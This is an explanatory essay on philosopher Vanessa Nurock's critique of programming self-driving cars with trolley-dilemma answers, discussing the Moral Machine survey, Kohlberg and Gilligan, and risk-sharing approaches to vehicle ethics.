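# Vanessa Nurock's critique of "moral machines" and trolley dilemmas for self-driving cars

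## Who is Vanessa Nurock, and what is she arguing against?

Vanessa Nurock is a French philosopher who works on justice, care ethics and new technologies. Since 2019 she has argued that programming a self-driving car with answers to trolley dilemmas cannot make it moral. In these thought experiments, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Nurock says the dilemmas have no right answer for a machine to learn, and that people who look for one risk coming to see morality itself as a series of forced choices.

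Nurock calls the wider project the automation of morality, by which she means treating morality as a set of rules that a machine could run. Her main example is self-driving cars, though she also has military machines and medical triage in mind. She objects to automating morality, not to AI in general.

### Career and writings

Nurock is professor of philosophy at Université Côte d'Azur and deputy director of its research centre in the history of ideas, according to the university's page *The Chair holder*. She also holds its UNESCO Chair in the Ethics of the Living and the Artificial, which Université Côte d'Azur (2022) presented to the public that September. The chair has three research areas, listed in the university's *Overview of the Chair* as freedoms and determinisms, gender, and responsibilities. Nurock wrote the first texts of the critique while she was in the political science department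 at Paris 8 University. She also led NANOCARE, which studied nanomedicine from the standpoint of care ethics, according to George Washington University's profile, *Vanessa Nurock*.

Two of her earlier books are relevant to her critique of moral machines. *Rawls, pour une démocratie juste* (2008) is about John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, who held that a just person has to understand justice and be moved by it. *Sommes-nous naturellement moraux ?* (2011) is about whether humans are naturally moral. Between the two, she edited a collection on Carol Gilligan, the American psychologist whose work gave rise to care ethics.

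Care ethics starts from relationships, needs and context, whereas most modern moral theories start from impartial rules. Gilligan proposed it in 1982, after finding that the dilemma tests of her senior colleague Lawrence Kohlberg did not accommodate people who tried to get out of the dilemma by talking. *¿Puede prestar cuidados la Inteligencia Artificial?* (Nurock, 2020) defines care ethics as an ethics and a politics that are relational and altruistic without self-sacrifice. Following the political theorist Joan Tronto, Nurock separates caring about someone, which is concern for them, from caring for someone, which is the work of looking after them. She calls this ethics feminist rather than feminine because, although people often expect women to provide care, she thinks a democracy needs it from everyone. She doesn't think care ethics has to compete with other moral theories.

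The fullest statement of Nurock's critique that can be compared with the Moral Machine is a twenty-page chapter, "Généalogie de la morale automatisée", in Parizeau and Kash's collection *La société robotisée* (2019). In it, she traces how psychologists, and later cognitive scientists, came to study morality through dilemmas, and sets out her main objections to building those dilemmas into cars. Her 2020 bibliography lists the same text as "Généalogie de la morale mécanisée".

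Also in 2019, she edited an issue of the journal *Cités* on the ethics and politics of AI and contributed an article on whether AI has a gender. Her work on this question has reached a wider audience than the rest. In 2023, Euronews cited her in *Does artificial intelligence have a gender?* as one of those who have shown that digital assistants often have feminine traits, beginning with their voices and first names.

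Nurock's 2020 article, "L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle faire du care ?", written in French and available in Spanish translation, joins the two lines. She argues that hiring more women and diversifying the data will not be enough, because part of the trouble is how designers frame the problems they give to machines. Her two test cases are moral machines and a pair of companion robots for chronically ill children. The article also uses a term that does not appear in the 2019 chapter, "the artificialisation of ethics", which means fixing one conception of ethics in code so that it passes for neutral and impartial.

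Nurock included the argument in her 2024 book, *Quelle éthique pour les nouvelles technologies ?*, which covers nanotechnology, cybergenetics and AI. Chapter IV again pairs "autonomous" machines with "relational" AI, and devotes some forty pages to "autonomous" machines and the automation of ethics, about twice the length of the 2019 chapter. Chapter V is titled "Le sophisme artificialiste", the French counterpart of "The Artificialistic Fallacy", an article she announced in 2020 as forthcoming. In *Care in an Era of New Technologies and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nurock puts care at the centre and asks what people can reasonably expect of these technologies. She seeks an alternative to both obstinate resistance and the managerial faith that technology will solve everything.

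### The trolley problem

The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original trolley case in 1967, in an article about abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot expected readers to agree that the driver should steer towards the one man. She then asked why the same readers would strongly object to a judge who has an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages, when both choices sacrifice one life to save five.

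In 1976 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle and added the footbridge version, in which the tram is again heading for five people and the only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. In the version that most people now meet first, a bystander replaces the driver and can pull a lever to divert the tram. Most people would pull the lever, but most would not push the man. The trolley problem, strictly speaking, is to find a principle that explains this difference or show that there is none.

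One candidate explanation is the doctrine of double effect, an old idea in moral theology. It allows a person to cause harm in pursuit of a good end if the harm is foreseen but not intended, if it is not the means to that end, and if the good is large enough to justify it. Pulling the lever meets these conditions, because the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails on the usual reading, because the rescue depends on his body. Foot herself preferred another explanation, that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

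Nurock tells the story of the trolley problem with some mockery in her chapter for Parizeau and Kash. The reader is out jogging, the driver has fainted in horror, and the side track holds only a heavy object at first, then a person. She then moves to the bridge and the fat man, who becomes a man with a large backpack in more polite versions. She treats both the death on the side track and the death under the bridge as foreseen but unwanted effects, which blurs the contrast that makes the two cases a problem. She is interested in the variations that follow, in which the five are criminals, or poor, or ill, or women, or the one is your fiancée. She calls this serial production of cases "tramwaylogie", or trolleyology.

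She also judges all these scenarios by a strict definition of a moral dilemma, as a choice between two options that are morally equally desirable or equally undesirable. Much of her case against using the scenarios in cars depends on that definition.

Her list of what-ifs shows that the purpose of trolley cases has changed. Foot and Thomson varied the structure of the act and said almost nothing about the people on the tracks. Once the victims' age, sex or wealth varies, the cases become survey questions about whose life people would rather save.

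### The Moral Machine

The largest such survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published its results in *Nature* as *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

A visitor saw two pictures of an accident that a self-driving car could not avoid, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved, and clicked on the outcome that seemed preferable. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car goes straight, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Each session had thirteen accidents, and afterwards visitors could fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

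The software varied nine things: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, people crossing legally or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. A few extra characters, such as criminals, doctors and pregnant women, were there mostly to keep the game from becoming repetitive.

A conventional survey could test two or three of these preferences at a time. Combining a dozen produces millions of possible scenarios, which is why the team wanted a game that could spread across the internet. To pull the preferences apart afterwards they used conjoint analysis, a method for estimating how much each feature counts when people choose between bundles of features. The quantity they estimated for each attribute is its average marginal component effect. For age it is

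ΔP = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old),

averaged over everything else that differed between the scenarios. A value of zero would mean that age made no difference to visitors. The estimate was 0.49, which is roughly the gap that would appear if visitors spared the young three times in four and the old one time in four.

Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to their manuscript, over 2.3 million people took part. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman most often. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, less strongly but still clearly. Among the 492,921 people who completed the questionnaire, age, education, gender,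 income, politics and religion changed the strength of these preferences only slightly and never reversed one.

Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least a hundred respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their nine scores, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Main members | Where it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, much of Europe | Contains distinct Scandinavian and Commonwealth sub-clusters |
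| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Much weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, for higher status, for women and for the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

All three shared a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people who obey the law. But visitors from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the greater number, and visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

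The sample was self-selected, since it consisted of people who found the site and chose to play. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but point to correlations with independent measures of culture. For example, the further a country was from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its answers differed from American ones (ρ = 0.49). This is decent evidence that the answers measured something real, but it does not make the players representative of their countries. Nor does the sample's size, 39.61 million decisions, because collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias.

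### What the results were for

The team said its purpose was to measure what the public expects of self-driving cars. A year before the *Nature* paper, its co-author Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics, discussed the project in *Voiture autonome*, a column for the newspaper *Libération*. Bonnefon (2017) wrote that the project does not claim to determine what is ethical. He argued that governments and manufacturers should know which crashes will outrage people before the cars are on the road, but he did not want lawmakers to copy the results into law.

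Bonnefon's example was the advice of a German expert commission, which had ruled out choosing victims by personal features such as age. He declined to judge the rule's merits, predicting only that the public would be scandalised the day a car sacrificed a child to avoid endangering an adult. Awad and colleagues argued similarly in *Nature* that policymakers need not give children priority, but if they refuse, they will have to explain why and be ready for the backlash. They wrote that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant.

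Nurock describes the site much more harshly. In her chapter she writes that the MIT team and colleagues in Toulouse designed it to mechanise morality, notably by putting programs into driverless vehicles. Her description is inaccurate as an account of what the researchers said they were doing. Bonnefon's disclaimer had been in print for nearly two years when the chapter appeared, and she does not list the *Nature* paper in the bibliography of either the 2019 chapter or the 2020 article.

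Still, she had some reason to read them that way. Awad and colleagues open their paper by saying that "we do not have the luxury of giving up on creating moral machines", and they suggest that the three strongest preferences may serve as "essential building blocks for machine ethics". Someone who thinks morality has no such building blocks will not be reassured by the survey being only advisory. The philosopher Paul Dumouchel made nearly the opposite complaint in the same year, arguing in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* (2019) that the experiment has very little to do with ethics and is essentially a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology.

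## How did morality come to look like something a machine could run?

In her chapter for Parizeau and Kash, Nurock argues that two lines of twentieth-century research both came to see morality as a set of rules. One was the psychology of moral development, from Jean Piaget to Lawrence Kohlberg. The other was cognitive science, which began to study moral judgement the way linguists study grammar. She starts with Rawls because he drew on both.

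### Rawls and the grammar of justice

Rawls wanted principles of justice that people could actually live by, so he had to explain the capacity that lets them do so, which he called the sense of justice. He described its development along Piaget's lines in a 1963 article and relied on Kohlberg in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his account, children whose parents love them and whose family is fair come to love their parents in return. On that basis, they later form ties of friendship and trust within a wider group if they see that its arrangements are just. Under just institutions, those ties grow into an attachment to the principles of justice themselves.

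Rawls also compared the sense of justice to language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that children can understand and produce sentences they have never heard because they have an unconscious knowledge of grammar. He called this knowledge "competence" and its use on a particular occasion "performance". Children also judge situations they have never met. Rawls wrote that an accurate account of this moral capacity would certainly need principles beyond the maxims people cite in everyday life. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) quotes the passage at length.

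A linguist can write down a grammar, and a computer might run it. Nurock insists that Rawls did not think of justice this way. On her reading of him, a just person must grasp the principles of justice freely and be moved by them, rather than apply them as a machine runs a program. As Rawls put it, the person must act from the principles and not merely in conformity with them. The capacity for justice includes trust and friendship, so it gives people a motive to act justly as well as a judgment about what is just.

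Hauser and colleagues, the psychologists who revived the analogy, imagine a "Rawlsian creature" whose mind works out who did what, with what intention and with what result, and reaches a judgement before any emotion or reasoning begins. On the strong version of their view, emotion affects how people behave but is not part of their moral competence. That is a reasonable hypothesis about judgement, but it leaves out half of what Rawls meant by a sense of justice.

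### Piaget's marbles

Piaget's book on moral judgement in children (1932) opens with boys playing marbles. He held that all morality consists of a system of rules, and that its essence is the respect people acquire for them. Marbles suited him because the children ran the game themselves. Older boys taught younger ones the rules and could change them, so the game had something like customary law, with its own case law. Piaget studied what he called practical morality by watching children play, and what he called verbal morality by questioning them about the rules and about short invented stories.

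Nurock argues that this choice of material already contains a theory, in which morality is social and worked out between equals who cooperate. She connects this with the First World War, which left Piaget wanting to understand cooperation in order to strengthen it. The rules he studied are very different from computer code, because the players follow them out of respect for one another and can renegotiate them.

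### Heinz, Jake and Amy

The Second World War was the decisive experience for Kohlberg, who wanted a universal standard that would rule out relativism. He narrowed morality to justice, and the study of morality to the reasons people give for their judgements. He said that justice was a principle, and that principles, unlike rules, have no exceptions. The principle was to weigh each person's claim impartially. A mature judge could imagine himself in the place of everyone involved and still accept the result.

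Kohlberg replaced Piaget's games with dilemmas. The finished test had three parallel interviews, each with three dilemmas: one set life against the law, one conscience against punishment, and one authority against a contract. The interviewer asked roughly ten questions about each dilemma and coded the replies by a strict procedure. Which option people chose did not affect their score. As Nurock explains in her 2020 article, Kohlberg used dilemmas because they had no right answer, so he could assess only the arguments.

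In the best known of them, a woman is dying of a rare cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a form of radium that might save her. A dose costs him $400 to make and he charges $4,000. Her husband, Heinz, has tried every legal means and borrowed from everyone he knows, but he has only $2,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay part of it later. The druggist refuses, saying he discovered the drug and wants to make money from it. Heinz, now desperate, thinks of breaking in and stealing the drug.

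Gilligan compared the replies of two eleven-year-olds. Jake said Heinz should steal the drug, because life is worth more than money. Amy said stealing it might save his wife, but Heinz might then go to prison and be unable to get her more if she fell ill again. Amy thought they should talk the problem through and find some way to raise the money.

Jake does well on Kohlberg's test because he ranks the two values that the dilemma sets against each other. Amy sees the problem as the druggist's refusal to help, so she looks for a way to change his mind instead of ranking the values. The interviewer keeps asking whether Heinz should steal, and Amy does badly because her replies don't fit the scoring categories. According to Nurock, Amy is trying to resolve the conflict, while the test requires her to choose a side. Nurock concludes that the either-or form of the question limits moral thinking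 before it starts.

A test meant to score reasoning should have been able to score Amy's. A defender of Kohlberg could object that she has changed the case, since Heinz has already borrowed what he could and pleaded with the druggist, which seems to rule out her solution. But one refusal does not prove that the druggist would never give way, and when Amy worries about prison and a relapse, she takes the story as given and follows it further than Jake does.

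Gilligan's broader claim, that women lean towards care and men towards justice, has weaker support. Jaffee and Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, pooled the existing studies and found that women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on care reasoning, while men scored 0.19 higher on justice reasoning. Both gaps are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man on care about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), a meta-analysis of 19 studies on a related trait, found an average effect of similar size, 0.25 in women's favour.

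This does little harm to Nurock's main argument, because she regards care ethics as feminist, not feminine. She needs only to show that some people answer as Amy did and get no credit for it on the test, even if boys answer that way just as often as girls. But in the 2020 article she also writes that the structure behind the programming is patriarchal, and that changing who collects the data will therefore not fix it. Small average differences between the sexes cannot support that claim. She would have to show whose way of reasoning the designers took as their standard, and in her chapter she says little more about this than that Kohlberg's implicit moral subject was a white, middle-class Western man.

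### From reasons to intuitions

In the early 2000s, Marc Hauser's group at Harvard put trolley cases on a website called the Moral Sense Test. They built on the doctoral work of John Mikhail, a legal scholar who had set out to develop Rawls's comparison with grammar. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) analysed some 5,000 visitors' judgments of whether various acts were morally permissible. In a variant of the lever case, 89% said that Denise, a passenger on the train, may turn it onto the side track. In the footbridge case, only 11% said that Frank may push the heavy man.

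Those two cases differ in several ways, since Frank also touches his victim and Denise does not. The team therefore wrote a closer pair, in which Ned and Oscar both throw a switch. Ned uses the harm to one man to save the five, while for Oscar the harm is only a foreseen side effect. Of the participants, 56% thought Ned's act was permissible and 72% thought Oscar's was, as the doctrine of double effect would predict.

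The researchers then asked people who had judged the two cases in a pair differently to explain why. They accepted any factual difference between the cases as a sufficient explanation, however odd. Even so, 70% of the 330 explanations they counted for Denise and Frank included no such difference. Some people said it was a gut feeling. Those who had read moral philosophy gave a difference more often, but most of them also failed to give one.

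Nurock finds two changes between Kohlberg and this kind of research. The first is that intuitions have replaced justifications. Kohlberg treated a person's reasons as the evidence of moral development. The newer researchers suspect that people make up most of their reasons afterwards, while the real causes of the judgement stay unconscious. Hauser and colleagues describe their break with Kohlberg in much the same way, objecting that he studied only the principles people can express. But "replaced" is a little too strong, because the Harvard group did collect justifications. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), using the same website, concluded that principles people regularly cite are at least available to conscious reasoning.

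The 2007 scoring supports Nurock's critique more than anything she cites. The coders began with 597 people's explanations of the Denise and Frank cases and discarded 267 of them, or 45%, because they were blank or added assumptions to the story, such as the possibility of a third option. They would have discarded Amy's answer too. Nobody can tell how many of the 267 resembled hers, since the discards also included doubts about whether a man's body can stop a train. An interview at least leaves a transcript that someone like Gilligan can reread, but visitors to the Moral Machine could only choose one of two outcomes and had nowhere to write such an answer.

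The second change is from prescription to description. Kohlberg wanted to know how people ought to reason, hoping to improve moral education, whereas trolley researchers want to know how people actually judge. The Harvard group said that they were studying judgement, not conduct, and that artificial dilemmas explore "only a fragment of our moral psychology". Nurock thinks description gets confused with prescription when someone uses such findings to program a machine. The finding that 89% of visitors would let Denise turn the train only describes those visitors, so an instruction that makes a car do the same needs its own justification.

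She is right about the distinction, though it is not always a mistake to move from people's judgements to norms. Rawls himself began with the judgements in which people have most confidence, then adjusted judgements and principles to each other until they fitted, a procedure he called reflective equilibrium. A survey does not include this adjustment, so it can record judgements that people would not keep on reflection. Visitors to the Moral Machine, for example, preferred to save athletes over overweight people, a judgement that many of them would probably drop if they had to defend it.

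Awad and colleagues, who created the site, are not entirely clear on this point. They want people to decide, as a community, what they believe to be right, and then to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". It is easy to confuse a community's considered decision with a pattern of clicks when both are called preferences.

### How far the Moral Machine belongs to this line

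The last step in Nurock's history has the least support. She writes that the trolley examples and the method passed into the programming of machines, but her evidence is mostly that the two websites exist, and her bibliography contains no engineering paper.

The researchers' own papers suggest a looser connection to Rawls, Piaget, Kohlberg and Mikhail. Before the Moral Machine went online, three of its creators, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, wrote *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (2015), which proposed using surveys to find rules for cars that the public would accept. They adapted the standard trolley experiments and credited the psychologist Joshua Greene, without mentioning any of those four. Greene is a rival of the Harvard group, who look for an unconscious grammar behind trolley judgements, while he explains them by the interplay of emotion and reasoning. The three also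 thought that existing trolley results "do not apply well" to self-driving cars, since nobody had asked whether people would buy a car that might sacrifice its owner. Their own surveys found that people were happier for others to have such a car than to buy one themselves.

The *Nature* paper has a direct link to the Moral Sense Test, because Awad and colleagues cite the 2007 study as one of several earlier surveys, alongside economists' work on whether people value young lives above old ones. They took their statistical method from political science. Nurock leaves out the economists' work. It probably explains better than trolleyology does why the site varied the victims' age and status, since Hauser's group had deliberately kept its characters anonymous so that group loyalties wouldn't affect the answers.

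The Moral Machine still resembles the trolley problem, and Nurock is not alone in seeing this. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), which disputes the Moral Machine's results on experimental grounds, also calls its design "trolley-type".

A genealogy can show which assumptions a method inherited. Even an unbroken line of descent would not show that the method is wrong, because a tool made for one purpose can work well for another. Nurock says that her genealogy reveals a morality limited to "a system of binary rules", and the history supports "binary" better than "rules". Piaget's players could rewrite their rules, Kohlberg put principles above rules, Rawls required a motive, and the Harvard group sought principles that most people cannot state. None of them thought of morality as a list of instructions. Both websites do, however, share with Kohlberg's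 interviews the story with two possible endings. The Moral Sense Test still asked people why they chose one, but the Moral Machine did not.

### The psychopath who knows the code

Nurock ends the chapter with an argument that does not depend on this history. She says that a machine cannot be motivated to act morally. If motivation did not matter, the moral sense would be only a sense of rules, and any psychopath who knew the code would be moral. Since that is absurd, morality must involve more than knowing rules. This is again Rawls's requirement that a just person be moved by the principles.

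In their essay on Rawls, Hauser and colleagues predict that a person without working emotional circuits would make normal moral judgements but behave badly, which is the case Nurock needs. Some research on psychopathy supports this prediction, including the study *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. Other findings count against it. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential experiment by Blair in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms when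 they respond to dilemmas.

Nurock's argument works even if she loses this empirical dispute, as long as one can imagine a person who knows every rule and cares about none of them.

The comparison with a car is more doubtful. A psychopath is dangerous because he knows the rules but has wishes that conflict with them. A car has no wishes, so it will follow its rules if the software works as its designers intended. A pedestrian might reasonably care more about whether the car follows its rules than about whether it has moral motives. The argument therefore shows that a rule-following car would not be a moral agent, but it leaves open whether its rules could be good.

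## Can trolley dilemmas tell a self-driving car what to do?

A car that cannot be moral could still follow good rules. Nurock thinks people are wrong to look for those rules in trolley dilemmas, because drivers hardly ever face such cases and the cases have no right answers. She adds that a car could contain a secret ranking of human lives, and that forced choices give people a poorer idea of what morality is.

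### Rare crashes and everyday risks

In her chapter for Parizeau and Kash, Nurock doubts that anyone can learn much about driving from situations that drivers seldom face. She concedes that trolley dilemmas might provide a template for resolving other cases, but she doesn't develop the idea. In her 2020 article, she grants that the dilemmas are closer to reality for a military drone, where someone does have a choice like that of the person at the trolley lever.

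Real crashes give Nurock's critique some support. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle in the street. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to person to other object, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers. The car needed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and stop, which required no decision about whom to spare.

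The best reply to Nurock comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. They argue that even if no car ever faces a trolley case, ordinary choices of speed and lane position across many cars will involve the same trade-off statistically. For example, when a car overtakes a cyclist with a truck in the next lane, giving the cyclist more room means driving closer to the truck.

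The following example uses invented numbers for a fleet of cars that makes this manoeuvre a billion times, with one passenger in each car. The expected deaths are the risk per pass multiplied by the number of passes.

| Setting | Risk per pass to cyclist | Risk per pass to passenger | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 30 | 10 | 40 |
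| Nearer the truck | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Middle of the gap, but slower | 2.2 in 100 million | 0.8 in 100 million | 22 | 8 | 30 |

Moving nearer the truck saves ten lives overall, but ten more passengers die. Slowing down also saves ten lives overall, so designers cannot choose between the two settings by counting deaths. Compared with slowing down, moving nearer the truck results in twelve fewer cyclist deaths and twelve more passenger deaths. On any single trip, the car almost certainly hits nobody. Slowing down further would reduce the risk to both groups, but some risk remains as long as the car moves, and its designers have to divide that risk between cyclists and passengers.

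*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes patents in which Google, and later Waymo, had a car compare manoeuvres by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. In another Google patent, the car may move away from a truck on one side even if this brings it closer to a small car on the other. A patent does not show what a company's cars actually do, but these patents show that companies have considered such trade-offs, which makes the trade-offs hard to dismiss as a philosopher's invention.

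The statistical trolley answers the complaint that such conflicts never arise, but it does much less to show that the Moral Machine's results can settle them. Visitors to the site knew exactly who would die, whereas a car on the road has to weigh how likely a collision is against how bad it would be. Krügel and Uhl point out that this trade-off disappears when people treat everyday traffic as a series of trolley cases.

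They therefore asked about risk directly. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users, and each person could slide it left or right through 99 positions. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position made a collision least likely. Participants still moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted line puts the car about 61 steps from the vehicle carrying five, compared with about 50 at the middle. When participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, the figure was about 58, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. In a follow-up with 108 of them, 92% knew that the middle was safest for the passenger. So people seem willing to accept a little extra risk for the sake of strangers, although their choices in the study may not predict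 whether they would buy such a car.

Engineers can also design a car's path-planning software to share risk among road users. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compares three planners over 2,000 simulated scenarios. One minimised only the car's own risk, one ignored risk, and one considered everyone's risk. Accounting for risk made all road users safer, and accounting for everyone's risk substantially lowered the risks to people outside the car, especially the most vulnerable.

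A group at North Carolina State University would rather study ordinary driving decisions than unavoidable crashes. According to the Quebec news site Pieuvre, Dario Cecchini, Veljko Dubljević and their colleagues wrote seven everyday scenarios for virtual reality, such as a parent trying to get a child to school on time. Each scenario has eight versions, which vary the driver's character or intention, the act and the outcome. In one version, a careful parent brakes at an amber light and arrives on time. In another, the parent speeds up, runs a red light and causes an accident. Participants rate the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10, and the team hopes to collect ratings from thousands of people and eventually use them to train cars.

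This proposal resolves Nurock's complaint about realism, and people giving ratings do not have to choose between two deaths. But a car has no character or intentions to rate, so it is unclear how much of the data would apply to cars.

### Whether a dilemma can have a right answer

Realism is the lesser problem for Nurock. In the 2020 article she calls it frankly aberrant to use dilemmas to find "correct" answers. Her argument runs as follows:

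1. In a moral dilemma, the two options are morally equally desirable or equally undesirable.
2. When two options are morally equal, neither is the right one.
3. The trolley cases that people want to build into cars are moral dilemmas.
4. So these cases have no right answers, and no machine can learn right answers from them.

Some researchers have looked for such answers. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive in virtual reality, confronted them with avatars of different ages and in different-sized groups, and offered the results as guidelines for self-driving cars. LaCroix points out that three of the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, also helped write a 2018 proposal for automating ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions on dilemmas. That proposal fits Nurock's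 description of the project much better than do the team's statements that it only wanted to inform policymakers.

The third premise is the weak one, because many Moral Machine scenarios do not fit her definition. When a car must hit either a dog or a child, the two options are not equally bad, and most people would say the same of one death and five. The definition fits better when the choice is between a man and a woman, or an executive and a homeless person, with everything else the same, since anyone who thinks all lives count equally will find those options equally bad. Someone who denies that numbers matter could say that one death and five also fit the definition, but Nurock does not argue for this.

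Even where the definition fits, her argument doesn't establish her conclusion. If two options are equal, the car does no worse by taking one than the other, so its designers could let it choose at random.

Perhaps she means that the options are incomparable rather than equal. Her own example is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which Sophie must choose whether her son or her daughter will live. Suppose someone had also offered her a loaf of bread for choosing her son. If the options had been exactly equal, the bread would have settled her choice, and it is obscene to think that it would. Incomparability fits Sophie's choice better than equality does, but it doesn't fit a choice between a dog and a child.

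Nurock also relies on moral residue, the guilt or regret that remains whichever option a person takes, and cites the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's 1983 article on dilemmas and guilt. She says nobody can imagine Sophie satisfied or free of guilt, and asks whether a passenger could rejoice that the car had made the right decision and run over one person instead of five. That would be grotesque, but mainly because of the rejoicing. A passenger could believe that the car took the less bad course and still be haunted by the death, as people often are after a choice they would make again. The right answer can be terrible, and the residue it leaves doesn't show that there is no right answer when one option is better.

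LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion with a safer argument, which does not require the options to be equal. By comparing trolley cases, philosophers learn that if someone has certain intuitions, then a certain principle explains them. Some engineers instead use dilemmas as a benchmark, which is a set of data together with a measure of how well software performs on it. Here the data are people's answers, so a high score means that the software agrees with the average respondent. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat this agreement as a test of ethics.

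The French philosopher Hubert Etienne makes a related complaint, summarised in Rigley's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (2022). He argues that the Moral Machine's visitors gave their first reactions instead of reasoning, and that adding up unreasoned answers does not produce reasoned knowledge.

These criticisms do not rule out trolley cases as a philosophical method. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, embraces the word "trolleyology" and argues that the feature critics usually mock is crucial to the method. Lawlor does not defend a particular answer to the lever case, which suggests that the method can be useful without one.

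LaCroix overstates one point by writing that moral dilemmas have no right answer by design. In a footnote to the same article, LaCroix allows that they could serve as tests if philosophers had established that, for example, utilitarianism is correct. So right answers may exist, even though engineers have no agreed set of them to test against. LaCroix and Luccioni broaden the criticism in *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics* (2025). They argue that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark assumes there are moral facts to measure against, and philosophers dispute whether there are. They would rather developers talked about values, because then someone has to ask whose values they are.

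A defender of dilemmas can still reply that a car must do something. If its brakes fail, it will either swerve or stay on course, and its designers will have influenced which, even if they never thought about it. That is true, but they need not rank anyone. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that, given what a car can know and how its tyres grip, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), an opinion by France's national committee on digital ethics, lists five possibilities:

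- keep the cars out of certain areas
- give them their own lanes
- let them choose at random in a dilemma
- write explicit rules for dilemmas into law
- let the ordinary control software run without treating dilemmas as a special case

Davnall's advice is for emergencies, however. It does not tell designers how much room to leave the cyclist beforehand.

### Hidden rankings of human lives

Nurock also worries about who would control a car's decisions about whom to save. A manufacturer could program the car to save its passengers no matter who else is harmed, she writes, or to secretly favour some people over others. A hacker could also change the program.

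This worry is hard to reconcile with her claim that no answer to a dilemma is morally acceptable. If she objects especially to a car that saves its passengers no matter who else is harmed, some ways of resolving a crash must be worse than others. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) supports this conclusion, arguing that distributing risk fairly rules out cars that systematically favor their occupants over people in other vehicles. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that manufacturers still have a commercial motive to build such cars, since customers may prefer them.

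Germany had addressed the ranking of victims before Nurock's chapter appeared. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by its transport ministry published twenty rules. According to CNPEN's summary, designers should avoid dilemmas as far as possible, and if one arises, the car should protect people ahead of animals and property, make no distinction between persons, and not sacrifice people uninvolved in the use of the vehicles. In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to ban weighing lives by personal characteristics.

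The French committee issued no comparable rule. It first objected that phrases such as "autonomous vehicle" and "decision to kill" make people think the car decides, when its designers have fixed its behaviour in advance. Like Nurock, the committee regards the dilemma as a thought experiment about human choices and denies that the car is a moral agent. But unlike her, it leaves open the option of explicit rules for dilemmas, provided engineers can implement them and legislators write them into law.

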